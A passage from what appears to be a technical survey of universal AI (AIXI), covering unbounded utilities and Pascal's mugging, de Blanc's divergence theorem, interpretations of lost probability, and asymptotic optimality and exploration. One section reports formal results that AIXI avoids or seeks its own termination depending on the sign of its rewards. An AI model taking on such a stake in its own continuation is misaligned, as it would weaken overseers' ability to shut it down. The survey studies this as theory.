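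Cannell claims that, for any utility function, the contribution of any set of futures to expected utility goes to zero as the set's probability goes to zero. Cannell argues that a program longer than the agent's history can contain that history and then continue in any way. After the agent pays, the world may dissolve into noise, or a god may appear and grant infinite heaven or infinite hell. Cannell concludes that over all these futures "the net reward summation necessarily collapses to zero".

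If utility lies between 0 and 1, the conclusion is correct because a set of futures with probability p contributes at most p to expected utility. This is the weight bound again, and it doesn't depend on cancellation. The conclusion is false if utility has no upper limit. For example, if the nth future has probability 2^(−n) and utility 2^n, each future contributes exactly 1, however improbable it is.

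When the history is orderly, most long programs that fit it describe an orderly world with extra detail rather than chaos. Suppose a program of 10,000 bits can reproduce a history of 1,000,000 bits, and consider the programs of 1,100,000 bits that fit that history. A program that stores the history bit by bit has about 100,000 bits left for other purposes, while one that computes it has about 1,090,000. Programs that compute the history therefore outnumber those that store it by roughly 2^990,000 to 1. The extra detail in these programs need not favour paying and refusing equally.

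Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, work out what exact cancellation would require. They allow rewards between −1 and 1 and give each environment a dual, which is identical except that every reward has the opposite sign. They construct a reference machine on which every program begins with one of two keywords. One keyword leaves the rewards as they are and the other reverses their signs, so each environment is exactly as complex as its dual. On this machine, the weighted sum of values over all environments is zero for any agent that ignores its rewards, such as one that always repeats the same action, because whatever it gains by luck in one environment it loses in the dual.

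Other machines lack this symmetry, and Alexander and Hutter note that an environment and its dual don't cancel when their complexities differ. If an environment has a 20-bit program and its dual has a 23-bit one, the dual has one eighth of the weight, and seven eighths of the environment's contribution remains.

Even on the symmetric machine, experience breaks the balance. If the agent has received a reward of 1 in every cycle, a deterministic environment that produces these rewards is still in the mixture, while its dual, which produces −1 each time, has been ruled out. Other environments remain that match the first one so far but reverse its rewards from now on. Their programs usually have to specify when the reversal happens, so they tend to be longer and have less weight. If they had equal weight after every history, the expected next reward would always be zero for every action, and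 the agent could never learn which actions bring reward.

Partial cancellation is more plausible. Suppose a million hypotheses share a weight of 0.03 equally, and each favours A or B by the full amount, independently and at random. Their net effect is then typically around 0.00003, a thousandth of the bound. But the universal prior does not divide weight equally, so a few of the heaviest hypotheses may account for most of the net effect. The hypotheses are also not independent, since a large family of them may share a feature that favours B. If the stakes are unlimited, random signs do not remove the problem, because a million equal terms with random signs typically add up to about a thousand times the size of one term.

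Cancellation also requires the sum to have a definite value. *Unconditionally Convergent Expected Utility* gives a simple case in which it does not. Let the nth outcome have probability 2^(−n) and utility (−2)^n/n, so that the contributions are −1, 1/2, −1/3, 1/4 and so on. In this order they add up to about −0.69. If four positive terms follow each negative one, the same contributions add up to 0. Lauwers and Vallentyne (2011), in *Value without Absolute Convergence*, look for ways to evaluate options of this kind, where the sum depends on the order of the terms and the problem doesn't specify an order. The difficulty cannot arise when all values lie between −1 and 1, because the sizes of the contributions then add up to at most the total weight of the hypotheses, which makes the sum the same in every order.

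## What the utility function must be like

AIXI's utility is discounted reward, which always lies between 0 and 1. Some goals do not fit this form, such as wanting as many happy years as possible, with no point at which further years stop counting. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* therefore lets the agent have a utility function that assigns a number to each whole history. The agent still follows the policy with the highest expected utility under the mixture. But for some utility functions that expectation does not exist, and for others no policy is best. The function must also assign a number to histories that break off, because some of AIXI's hypotheses stop producing percepts.

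### Payoffs that outgrow their weights

The story of the stranger with magic powers who demands $5 comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Pascal's Mugging*. Yudkowsky traces the problem to how Solomonoff's theory measures complexity. The universal prior penalises a hypothesis for the length of its program, but not for the time or memory the program needs, and short programs can describe very large numbers. In Donald Knuth's up-arrow notation, 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is 3^27 or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing 7.6 trillion threes. The stranger threatens 3↑↑↑↑3 people. Magic powers take many bits to specify, so the threat is very improbable, but its probability is still far greater than 1/(3↑↑↑↑3).

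*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story with Blaise Pascal as the victim. The mugger checks that Pascal maximises expected utility and that his utility function adds up happy days of life. The second condition matters because such a sum has no upper limit.

Suppose 1,000 bits of program are enough to reproduce an agent's history and then deliver a payoff of 2^(2^m), and 10 more bits specify the number m:

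| m | Weight of the program | Payoff | Weight × payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2^(−1,010) | 2^512 | 2^(−498) |
| 10 | 2^(−1,010) | 2^1,024 | 2^14 |
| 11 | 2^(−1,010) | 2^2,048 | 2^1,038 |

Very large values of m need more than 10 bits, but the weight then falls only a little faster than 1/m. The payoff is squared each time m goes up by 1, so the contributions keep growing.

*The trouble with unbounded utility functions* describes a similar family of programs. Each one stores the agent's whole history and then simulates a long happy life m↑↑↑m times. These programs fit any history, so the agent faces "chronic Pascal's mugging" even if no stranger ever threatens it. A single mugging still leaves the agent with a definite, if unwelcome, recommendation to pay. But with infinitely many such hypotheses, the sum that defines expected utility does not converge, so the agent has no recommendation.

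### De Blanc's theorem

De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proves this for every unbounded computable utility function. In his model, the environment is an unknown function that takes a whole number chosen by the agent and returns a whole number. The agent has tried finitely many inputs so far, and its hypotheses include every computable function that agrees with the results.

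The theorem assumes that the weight of the hypothesis computed by program number n is at least some positive number that a program can calculate from n. The universal prior meets this condition. No program can calculate 2^(−K) exactly, but about 2 × log₂ n bits are always enough to specify n, so the weight is at least a constant divided by n². The theorem also assumes that the absolute value of the utility never falls below some unbounded computable function of the environment's output. Any unbounded computable utility function satisfies this, since its own absolute value can serve as the lower bound.

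The proof considers an input k that the agent has not tried:

1. Let B(x) be the largest output that any of the programs numbered up to x gives for k, leaving out programs that never finish. Like the busy-beaver function, B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. Otherwise, some computable function F would be greater than B everywhere. A program can make use of its own number, by a theorem of Stephen Kleene, so there is a program, with some number q, that outputs F(q). But B(q) is then at least F(q), which is a contradiction.
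2. Turn each program n into a hypothesis that fits the agent's data. For inputs the agent has tried, the hypothesis returns the known results. For any other input, it runs program n on k and then searches for a number whose utility is at least as large in size as program n's output.
3. Among the hypotheses made from the programs up to x, at least one now has a utility of size B(x) or more. The inverse of its weight is at most some computable function of x. Since B exceeds that function infinitely often, weight times utility is at least 1 in size for infinitely many hypotheses.

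A series with infinitely many terms of size 1 or more cannot converge, so the expected utility is undefined for input k and for every other untried input. If the utility function is bounded, its expected utilities always converge, because the weights have a finite sum. A computable utility function therefore has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

A comment on Paul Christiano's post *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* sketches a shorter argument for priors that include hypotheses involving chance. A program can draw a target at random, choosing 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, and then search for an outcome whose utility is at least that large. Each possible target adds at least 1 to the expected utility, so the expected utility under this hypothesis alone is infinite, and the universal prior gives the hypothesis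 a positive weight.

### Changing the hypotheses instead

One attempted counterexample to the theorem uses an unbounded utility function, equal to the output itself. Hypothesis i has probability 3/4^i and never produces an output above 2^i, so it contributes at most 3/2^i to the expected utility. Summed over all hypotheses, the expected utility is at most 3.

The arithmetic is right, but the theorem requires the agent to consider every computable function that fits the data, and this agent does not. These functions include some that match hypothesis 4 on every input tried so far and return something else on all the others. The person who proposed the counterexample accepted this reply.

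The example shows that an agent with fewer hypotheses could have an unbounded utility function. Such an agent would have to give zero weight to some hypotheses that no evidence has refuted, such as that the laws of physics hold on every day but one.

Another proposal, which commenters on Christiano's post call a "leverage penalty", keeps all the hypotheses but reduces the weight of those with very high payoffs. Dividing each weight by the size of the payoff would make the sum converge. The theorem would not apply, because calculating a payoff may take forever, so no program could compute the lower limit on the weights that the theorem requires. But the prior would no longer depend on simplicity alone. Two programs of the same length could have very different weights only because the agent cares more about what one predicts.

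### Agents that act repeatedly

In the 2007 model, the agent makes a single choice of input. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that acts and receives percepts in every cycle, as AIXI does. The agent's utility function applies to the entire infinite sequence of percepts.

This version requires only that a program can sometimes compute a guaranteed minimum utility from the beginning of a percept sequence, and that these minimums have no upper limit. The utility itself need not be computable. The undiscounted sum of rewards between 0 and 1 meets these conditions, since after 1,000 rewards of 1 the total is certain to be at least 1,000. Under these conditions, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If the utility is also unbounded below in the same sense, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

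Taking the difference in expected utility between two actions, A and B, does not remove the divergence, although it could cancel the environments in this proof, which produce the same percepts whatever the agent does. With a few more bits, a program can make the payoff depend on the agent's first action. Some environments then give their enormous payoff only after A and others only after B, so the difference is also a series that does not converge.

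De Blanc doubts one of his premises, that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. He compares it to assuming that people care about their perceptions of family and friends rather than family and friends themselves. If utility depends on the world in some other way, the theorem does not apply, and whether the sum converges depends on the particular utility function.

He lists three other ways to avoid the problem: a smaller set of hypotheses, an uncomputable utility function, or a bounded one, which he considers perhaps the simplest. His example of an uncomputable function sets the utility of a percept sequence equal to its Kolmogorov complexity, K. This works for his illustrative prior, which gives program number i a weight of 2^(−i). It fails with AIXI's weights, because the sum of K × 2^(−K) over all objects is infinite. An unbounded utility function for AIXI would have to grow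 more slowly than Kolmogorov complexity.

### What a bound costs

Someone who thinks that value has no limit will find a bound on utility hard to accept. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, illustrate this with a story about a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every swap looks like a good deal, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of getting the promised 10^50,000 years.

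An agent with a bounded utility stops swapping at some point. Suppose N years have a utility of N/(N + 100), which approaches 1 as N grows:

| Years | Probability | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9970 | 0.9064 |
| 10,000 | 0.9960 | 0.9861 |
| 100,000 | 0.9950 | 0.9940 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9940 | 0.9939 |

This agent keeps the ticket for 100,000 years. It would refuse any number of years at the next probability, however large, because the expected utility would still be slightly lower. Beckstead and Thomas call this attitude timidity and its opposite recklessness. A reckless agent would give up any certain benefit for an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently large one. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of ranking such gambles is timid, reckless or intransitive. An agent that maximises expected value is timid exactly when value has an upper bound.

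They argue that timidity is implausible even when the original benefit was unlikely. Suppose a mechanism has a 10% chance of being activated, in which case it saves 1,000 lives. An improved version saves 10,000, but has a 1% failure rate, and saves 999 when it fails. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 if it fails. After 1,000 such improvements, the mechanism saves 10^1003 lives with probability 0.099 and otherwise none. If a timid agent prefers the original, it must reject at least one of these improvements, even though each one, if activated, almost certainly saves ten times as many lives and at worst saves one fewer.

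A bound on utility can also make the value of an action depend on remote events. Suppose the utility of N good lives is N/(N + 10^9). Creating a billion good lives raises utility by 0.5 if no others exist, but by only about a millionth if a trillion already exist in distant galaxies. Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty could have only trivial value because of what happened long ago in other galaxies.

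But giving up the bound also causes serious problems, even apart from AIXI's prior. Christiano's argument in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* uses a sequence of prizes, each more than twice as good as the last. For example, a gamble could offer prizes worth 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on. Replacing each prize with a coin toss between nothing and the next prize is always an improvement, since a coin toss for 3 is worth 1.5 instead of 1, and a coin toss for 7 is worth 3.5 instead of 3. A gamble in which every prize has improved should itself be better. But the new gamble gives nothing with probability 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2, the prize worth 1 with probability 1/4, the prize worth 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. This is the same as the original gamble, so the gamble would have to be better than itself.

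Christiano considers bounding the utility function by far the easiest way to avoid this result, but points out that people may not be free to choose their preferences for convenience. In a comment on the post, he quotes a similar earlier objection, that "the utility function is not up for grabs". The objection has some force for a person who reflects on what is valuable, but it doesn't help an agent with AIXI's prior and decision rule, which cannot compare its options if its utility function is computable and unbounded.

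Bounding the utility function also does not make an agent immune to muggers. If losing $5 lowers an agent's utility by a trillionth of its full range, and a mugger threatens a loss of the full range, the agent will pay if it thinks paying reduces the chance of that loss by more than one in a trillion. The mugger can no longer win by naming a larger number, but the agent still has to judge how much paying would reduce the chance of the loss.

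### A bound without a best policy

If the utility function is bounded, every policy has an expected utility, but there may still be no policy with the highest one. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives a version of the earlier waiting example in which the agent does not discount and gets a single reward of 1 − 1/t if it first acts in cycle t.

The utility never exceeds 1, so it is bounded. But as before, waiting one more cycle is always better and waiting forever earns nothing, so no policy is optimal.

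The paper excludes such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous. This means that, for every infinite history, the highest and lowest utilities (strictly, the supremum and infimum) among all histories that share its first n cycles both approach that history's own utility as n grows. Once enough cycles have passed, later events can change the utility only slightly.

The waiting example violates this condition at the history in which the agent waits forever. That history has a utility of 0, but however long the agent has waited, it can still get a reward as close to 1 as it likes, so the upper number stays at 1 instead of approaching 0. Discounting removes the problem. With γ = 0.95, acting in cycle t is worth 0.95^t × (1 − 1/t), and after n cycles of waiting no continuation is worth more than 0.95^n, which approaches 0 as n grows. The best time to act is then cycle 5, for a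 discounted reward of about 0.62.

With finitely many actions and percepts, a continuous utility function always has an optimal policy. The proof is similar to the earlier one for discounted reward.

In this setting, a continuous utility function must also be bounded. Suppose utility had no upper limit. The first cycle can go only finitely many ways, so utility must still be unbounded after at least one of them. The same holds for each later cycle, so some infinite history leaves utility unbounded after any number of cycles. But if the function were continuous, the highest utility still possible would approach the utility of that history, which is finite. De Blanc's theorem for repeated interaction therefore concerns either utilities that are not continuous, such as the undiscounted sum of rewards, or agents with infinitely many possible percepts.

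Continuity excludes some goals that are easy to state, such as maximising long-run average reward. No finite number of cycles affects that average, so after any beginning it can still be anything between 0 and 1. An optimal policy for such a goal may exist in a particular environment, but the general proof does not guarantee one.

### Lost probability as death

The mixture ξ is a semimeasure, so after a given history and action, the probabilities of the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, meaning it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. If the probabilities add up to 0.97, the agent has a 3% chance of dying in that cycle.

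"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" compares an environment that can stop with one that never does. In the second, the probability of stopping goes instead to a death percept, which then repeats forever with a reward of 0. Every policy has the same value in both environments. The standard definition of value therefore treats death as a state with zero reward, even though nobody chose that number explicitly.

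Death has value 0, so no outcome is worse than death if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and none is better if they lie between −1 and 0. Suppose an agent can either receive 0.5 in every cycle forever or take an action that certainly kills it. The values are 0.5 and 0, so it stays alive. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the values become −0.5 and 0, and the agent chooses death. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment always avoids certain immediate death when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and always seeks it when they lie between −1 and 0, provided that it has an alternative whose value is not zero.

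Unlike in an ordinary decision problem, subtracting the same amount from every reward here changes which policy is best, because the value of death stays at zero while all the other values move. A designer can avoid this by including an explicit death percept and shifting its reward along with the rest. Martin and colleagues also suggest using the effect as a safety device, since an agent with negative rewards would have a reason to end itself once it became capable enough. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be dangerous.

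Under the death interpretation, surviving makes AIXI more confident that its environment is safe. For example, one environment might have a 1% chance of ending in every cycle, while another never ends but is otherwise identical. Each percept the agent receives is slightly more probable in the safe environment. After 500 cycles, the odds in favour of the safe environment have grown by a factor of about 150, even if the dangerous one is real. Only the agent's death would be evidence for the dangerous environment, and the agent cannot observe its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that, in any computable environment, AIXI's estimate of the risk from the actions it takes approaches zero. The estimate can stay high for an action it never takes, such as jumping off a cliff.

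Cole Wyeth considers the death interpretation insufficiently justified in *AIXI with general utility functions*. One reason for doubt is that programs can stop for reasons unrelated to danger. Wood and colleagues showed that, for sequences, the universal distribution loses at least a certain share of its probability after n symbols, and that this share is larger when n has a short description. The guaranteed loss is therefore greater after 2^20 symbols than after a nearby number with no pattern, but there is no reason to expect an agent to die at round numbers. Conversely, an accident that destroyed the agent's camera might produce endless blank percepts, which a program can predict without stopping.

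### Lost probability as ignorance

The alternative in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* is to treat a program that stops as making no further predictions. The history continues, but part of the agent's probability is not assigned to any particular continuation. The agent then has a set of probability distributions, one for each way of dividing this unassigned probability among the possible continuations.

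To choose a policy, the agent needs a single number, and the paper calculates it with the Choquet integral, which Gustave Choquet introduced in 1954. For a utility u that is never negative, the integral is

∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, over all levels b from 0 upwards,

where ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that the semimeasure definitely assigns to a utility of at least b. For the bounded utilities considered here, the result equals the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set. This is the worst-case rule that fits Ellsberg's urn, but the agent applies it only to the missing probability and averages over the rest as usual.

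For example, suppose a machine prints nothing with probability 1/2 and otherwise prints fair coin tosses. A sequence has utility 1 if it begins with 1 and utility 0.2 if it begins with 0. The utility is certain to be at least 0.2, and the probability definitely assigned to a higher utility is only 1/4, so the integral is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.4. Assigning all the missing probability to sequences that begin with 0 gives the same result. The expected utility is 0.3 if the agent treats silence as death with a utility of 0, and 0.6 if it rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

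For discounted reward, the death and ignorance interpretations give the same values if the lowest possible reward is 0. The worst continuation is then an endless series of zeros, which adds nothing to the rewards the agent already has. AIXI's standard value is therefore also a worst-case value, and we cannot tell from the agent's behaviour which interpretation is correct.

The interpretations can lead to different choices if the lowest possible reward is not 0. In the paper's "perilous" environment, the agent chooses action 1 or action 2 in every cycle, and the reward equals the action's number. Action 1 is safe, but each time the agent takes action 2, the environment has a 1/2 chance of stopping before it gives the reward. The reward in cycle t has a discount weight of 2^(−t), so the weights sum to 1.

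An agent that always takes action 1 gets 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that always takes action 2 receives its reward in cycle t with probability 2^(−t), so this policy is worth

2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

On the death interpretation, the agent should therefore take action 1. Even taking action 2 once and then action 1 forever is worth only 0.75.

On the ignorance interpretation, the history continues after the environment stops making predictions. The only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation gives 1 in every cycle. If the predictions stop in cycle t, the total is 2 for the part before that cycle, in proportion to its discount weight, and 1 for the rest, or 2 − 2^(1−t) altogether. Averaging over t gives 4/3, so action 2 is now better. The choice also depends on which rewards the agent considers possible and, on the death interpretation, on where zero lies:

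| Interpretation | Possible rewards | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Death, all rewards lowered by 2 | −1 and 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Ignorance | 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Ignorance, all rewards lowered by 2 | −1 and 0 | −1 | −2/3 |
| Ignorance, with 0 added as a possible reward | 0, 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 |

Lowering all the rewards reverses the choice under the death interpretation but not under the ignorance interpretation, where the worst continuation is lowered too. The ignorance interpretation has a different weakness, which is that adding 0 to the list of possible rewards reverses the choice even though the perilous environment never gives that reward.

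The death interpretation also allows more utility functions, because a designer can assign any utility to a history that ends. For example, a good life that ends can rank above the same life followed by endless misery. The Choquet integral always gives the unfinished history the utility of its worst continuation, but it makes expected utilities somewhat easier to approximate. If a program can approximate a continuous, nonnegative utility function from below, a program can also approximate the worst-case value from below. This may not be possible for the standard value under the death interpretation when rewards are negative.

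The paper suggests looking for a principled way to rescale the probabilities, and does not claim that ignorance justifies pessimism. Solomonoff's rescaling ignores the programs that have stopped and divides their share among the others in proportion to their predictions. In the perilous environment, rescaling would remove the danger, and always taking action 2 would be worth 2.

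## What the agent learns, and what it never finds out

An agent that maximises expected reward needs to know how much reward its own policy will bring. AIXI's estimate of this approaches the truth if the true environment, written μ (mu), is among its hypotheses. Leike proves that, for any policy π,

V(π, ξ, h) − V(π, μ, h) → 0 as the history h grows,

with probability 1, provided that π itself produces the history by acting in μ. This is *on-policy convergence*.

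The proof starts from dominance, which ensures that anything possible under μ is also possible under ξ. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two sets of predictions related in this way merge, meaning that as the history grows, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event shrinks to zero, including events that concern the whole infinite future.

The predictions of μ and the mixture ξ merge because the ratio μ(h)/ξ(h) converges. The ratio never exceeds 1/w_μ, where w_μ is the prior weight of μ, and its expected value under ξ after the next percept equals its current value. A bounded quantity with this property converges with probability 1. Once the ratio has almost stopped changing, future percepts can hardly favour either μ or ξ over the other, so the two must give nearly the same predictions.

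The last step is to show that close probabilities give close values. A value is the average of a quantity between 0 and 1, so if no event's probability differs by more than 0.01 between μ and ξ, the values of π under μ and ξ differ by at most 0.01. The theorem doesn't bound how long the estimate takes to become this accurate.

### A belief the agent never tests

On-policy convergence applies only to the policy the agent follows. Suppose an agent has two buttons, Left and Right. Left always gives a reward of 0.5. In the safe environment, Right always gives 1. In the trap environment, the first press of Right ends reward forever. The agent assigns the trap environment a weight of 0.6.

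Pressing Left forever has a value of 0.5. Pressing Right has a value of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4, so AIXI presses Left. Left is certain to yield 0.5 in both environments, so seeing that reward leaves the weights at 0.6 and 0.4, and AIXI repeats the same calculation in every later cycle. Its estimate of its own value, 0.5, is correct from the start, but if the environment is the safe one, AIXI gets only half the reward it could have had.

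In the earlier two-button example, the agent lost only one cycle's reward if a test of Right failed, so with many cycles left it would test even an unlikely hypothesis. Here it loses all future reward if the test fails, and having more cycles left doesn't make the test more worthwhile. AIXI avoids Right whenever the trap has a weight above 1/2, whatever the discount factor.

This example needs only two deterministic environments, both with positive weight. Sunehag and Hutter note that Bayesian agents can fail to act optimally even with so few environments to consider. A badly chosen reference machine can give the agent the same reason to avoid almost every action it has not tried.

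### Standards for the long run

To say precisely what AIXI fails to achieve, researchers compare a policy's value with the best value still attainable after the same history. The gap is V*(μ, h) − V(π, μ, h). Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define a strong and a weak standard, and Leike discusses two others:

| Standard | What must shrink to zero in every environment of the class |
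|---|---|
| Strong asymptotic optimality | The gap, with probability 1 |
| Asymptotic optimality in mean | The expected gap |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | The average of the gaps in all cycles so far, with probability 1 |
| Self-optimising | The gap after histories that some other policy produced |

The weak standard allows infinitely many serious mistakes if they become rare enough. Leike describes an agent with two levers, one that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 0. The agent pulls the bad lever in cycles 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. It does this only 20 times in the first million cycles, and its average gap goes to zero. But with γ = 0.95, the gap is at least 0.05 whenever the agent is about to pull the bad lever, so it fails the strong standard.

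### Where AIXI succeeds

AIXI does well on the self-optimising standard. Suppose that a policy π produces the history in μ, and that there are policies π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, one for each cycle, whose gaps after this history shrink to zero in every environment of the class. Hutter proved that AIXI's gap in μ then shrinks to zero after the same history. The proof rests on two inequalities:

w(μ | h) × (AIXI's gap in μ) ≤ Σ w(ν | h) × (AIXI's gap in ν) ≤ Σ w(ν | h) × (πₜ's gap in ν),

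where the sums cover all environments ν. The first inequality holds because no gap is negative. The second holds because AIXI has the highest weighted average value of all policies, and therefore the smallest weighted average gap. The right side shrinks to zero, while the true environment keeps a posterior weight above some positive number. If that weight stays above 0.1 and the right side has fallen to 0.001, AIXI's gap in μ is at most 0.01.

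Leike reports that this theorem caused great confusion because Hutter's statement did not make clear which policy produces the history. AIXI will make near-optimal use of a history collected by a thorough explorer, but the theorem does not imply that AIXI would collect such a history by itself.

In a *Markov decision process*, the next percept depends only on the latest percept and the agent's action. If the process is also *ergodic*, the agent keeps returning to every state whatever it does, so it can recover from any mistake. Hutter showed that a Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are all ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states is strongly asymptotically optimal, provided its horizon grows without limit.

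In this proof, πₜ ignores the history and explores from scratch, starting in cycle t, until it has learned the process to the desired accuracy. Suppose this takes 1,000 cycles. If the reward in cycle t has weight 1/t², the next 1,000 cycles hold about half the remaining discount weight at cycle 1,000, but only 1% at cycle 99,000. The share taken up by exploration keeps shrinking as t grows, so πₜ meets the theorem's condition after any history, including AIXI's own. With γ = 0.95, the next 1,000 cycles hold practically all the remaining weight at every t, and the argument fails.

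The result applies to AIXI's decision rule with a shorter list of hypotheses. AIXI's full list also includes environments with traps. Leike points out that with an unsuitable prior, the expected risk of a trap can keep the agent from exploring even when the true environment is an ergodic Markov decision process.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI, with its full list of environments, was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 for every Bayesian agent whose fixed prior gives each computable environment a positive weight.

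Leike's version of the proof uses an environment in which Left always gives a reward of 1/2 and Right sends the agent on a detour with no reward that leads back to the start. A detour that begins in cycle t lasts until only a fraction 1/t of the discount weight remains. With γ = 0.95, a detour lasts 135 cycles if it begins in cycle 1,000 and 270 cycles if it begins in cycle 1,000,000.

Suppose AIXI took infinitely many detours. At the start of each one, the true value of its policy would be at most 1/t, so by on-policy convergence its estimate would also have to approach zero. But the environment is deterministic, so its posterior weight never falls below its prior weight w, and pressing Left forever is always worth at least w/2 under the mixture. AIXI chooses the policy with the highest estimated value, so its estimate must also be at least w/2. This is a contradiction, so AIXI takes only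 finitely many detours.

A second environment behaves exactly like the first until AIXI has finished its last detour, but from then on pressing Right gives a reward of 1. AIXI receives the same percepts as before, so it keeps pressing Left. Its gap is 1/2 in every later cycle, so it fails the weak standard as well as the strong one.

Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". The second environment predicts everything AIXI observes, so its posterior weight never falls below its prior weight. AIXI leaves it untested because testing it would lose more reward than AIXI expects to gain. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI as exploring until it is sufficiently certain about its environment, but the proof shows that it can also stop because of this expected loss.

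### What no deterministic policy can do

Lattimore and Hutter asked whether any other policy could do better, and proved three negative results for the class of all deterministic computable environments. They write about agents in general, but their policies are deterministic, and Leike emphasises that the results on strong and weak optimality hold only for such policies.

No deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the discount is computable. Suppose Up always pays 1/2 and Down pays nothing. With γ = 0.95, a run of six Downs lowers the policy's value at the start of the run by at least 0.13, so a strongly asymptotically optimal policy must stop making such runs after some cycle T. A second environment is identical, except that from cycle T on, the sixth Down in a row and every Down after it pay 1. The policy never makes the run that would earn this reward, so it gets at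 most 1/2, while pressing Down forever is worth 0.77. For any computable discount, the same construction produces a gap of at least 1/4 between the policy's value and the optimal value.

A randomized policy can escape this argument. Suppose it presses Down in cycle t with probability t^(−1/6). This probability shrinks to zero, so the expected loss does too. But six Downs in a row have probability roughly 1/t, and the sum of 1/t over all cycles is infinite, so such runs keep occurring forever. There is therefore no fixed cycle T after which somebody could hide a reward and be sure the policy would never find it.

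The second result is that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal. An environment can contain a copy of the policy and give a reward of 1 for any action except the one the policy takes. The policy gets 0 in every cycle, while a policy that always chooses a different action gets 1. Lattimore and Hutter observe that such an environment is about as complex as the policy itself. They consider this a problem mainly if the world is adversarial or if the environment is itself a learning agent.

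The third result is that no deterministic policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal for a far-sighted agent whose discount weight on cycle k is 1/(k(k + 1)). With this discount, half of the weight remaining in cycle t lies before cycle 2t. An environment can give a reward only after a run of Downs from cycle t to cycle 2t. To keep ruling this out, a policy would have to spend a fixed share of its cycles on tests, so its average gap would not go to zero.

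Lattimore and Hutter construct an uncomputable policy that does meet the weak standard when the discount is geometric. It usually acts as if the first environment on its list that fits the history were the true one. In each cycle t, it also starts, with probability 1/t, a burst of random actions lasting log t cycles. In the first million cycles it starts about 14 bursts on average, none longer than about 20 cycles. The bursts must get longer because some environments reveal a reward only after a long series of correct actions.

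### Agents that explore on purpose

Random bursts waste effort on experiments that cannot teach the agent anything. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, measures a policy's *expected information gain*, which is the number of bits by which the agent expects the policy to reduce its uncertainty about the environment. In the trap example, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 amount to 0.97 bits of uncertainty. Pressing Right would remove all of it, and pressing Left would remove none.

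In each cycle, BayesExp computes the highest information gain available within its horizon. If that gain exceeds a threshold, it follows the most informative policy for the whole horizon. Otherwise it acts like AIXI for one cycle. The threshold falls towards zero, so the agent eventually tests anything it can still learn noticeably from. Lattimore proved that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if its horizon grows more slowly than its age.

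An agent that maximises information gain also learns the value of actions it does not regularly take. A related agent seeks percepts that are hard to predict, but Leike notes that random noise distracts it.

Thompson sampling explores because it acts on hypotheses drawn at random. In the trap example it draws the safe environment with probability 0.4 and then presses Right. Leike explains why this kind of exploration succeeds by sorting hypotheses into three groups:

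1. Some hypotheses recommend a policy that is nearly optimal in the true environment, and drawing one of these does no harm.
2. Others promise too much. The agent follows their advice, gets less reward than they predicted, and lowers their weight.
3. Others promise too little. Following their advice may reveal nothing, but whenever the agent draws from the first group it gets more reward than these hypotheses predicted.

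This argument works for deterministic environments, and Leike uses a different proof for those that involve chance. The true environment belongs to the first group, so the agent never stops drawing from it. Thompson sampling meets the standard in mean under any discount, including the far-sighted ones under which deterministic policies fail.

It does not meet the strong standard. In Leike's counterexample, a sampled hypothesis sometimes commits the agent to two exploratory steps. After the first step, turning back would be better, but the agent continues because it has not yet drawn a new hypothesis. With γ = 0.95, the agent loses at least 0.024 each time, and this happens infinitely often.

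*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents an agent that does meet the strong standard, called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq explores at random, and the more it expects an experiment to reduce its uncertainty about the environment, the more likely it is to try it. The guarantee covers all computable environments, including those that involve chance, but only for an agent with a bounded horizon.

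### Self-AIXI: predicting oneself instead of planning

Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI in 2023. AIXI finds the value of an action by searching through everything it could do afterwards. Self-AIXI instead predicts what it will do afterwards. Like AIXI, it has a mixture ξ over environments. It also has a mixture ζ (zeta) over policies, which it updates on its own past actions. It takes the action with the highest expected reward, using ξ to predict percepts and ζ to predict its later actions.

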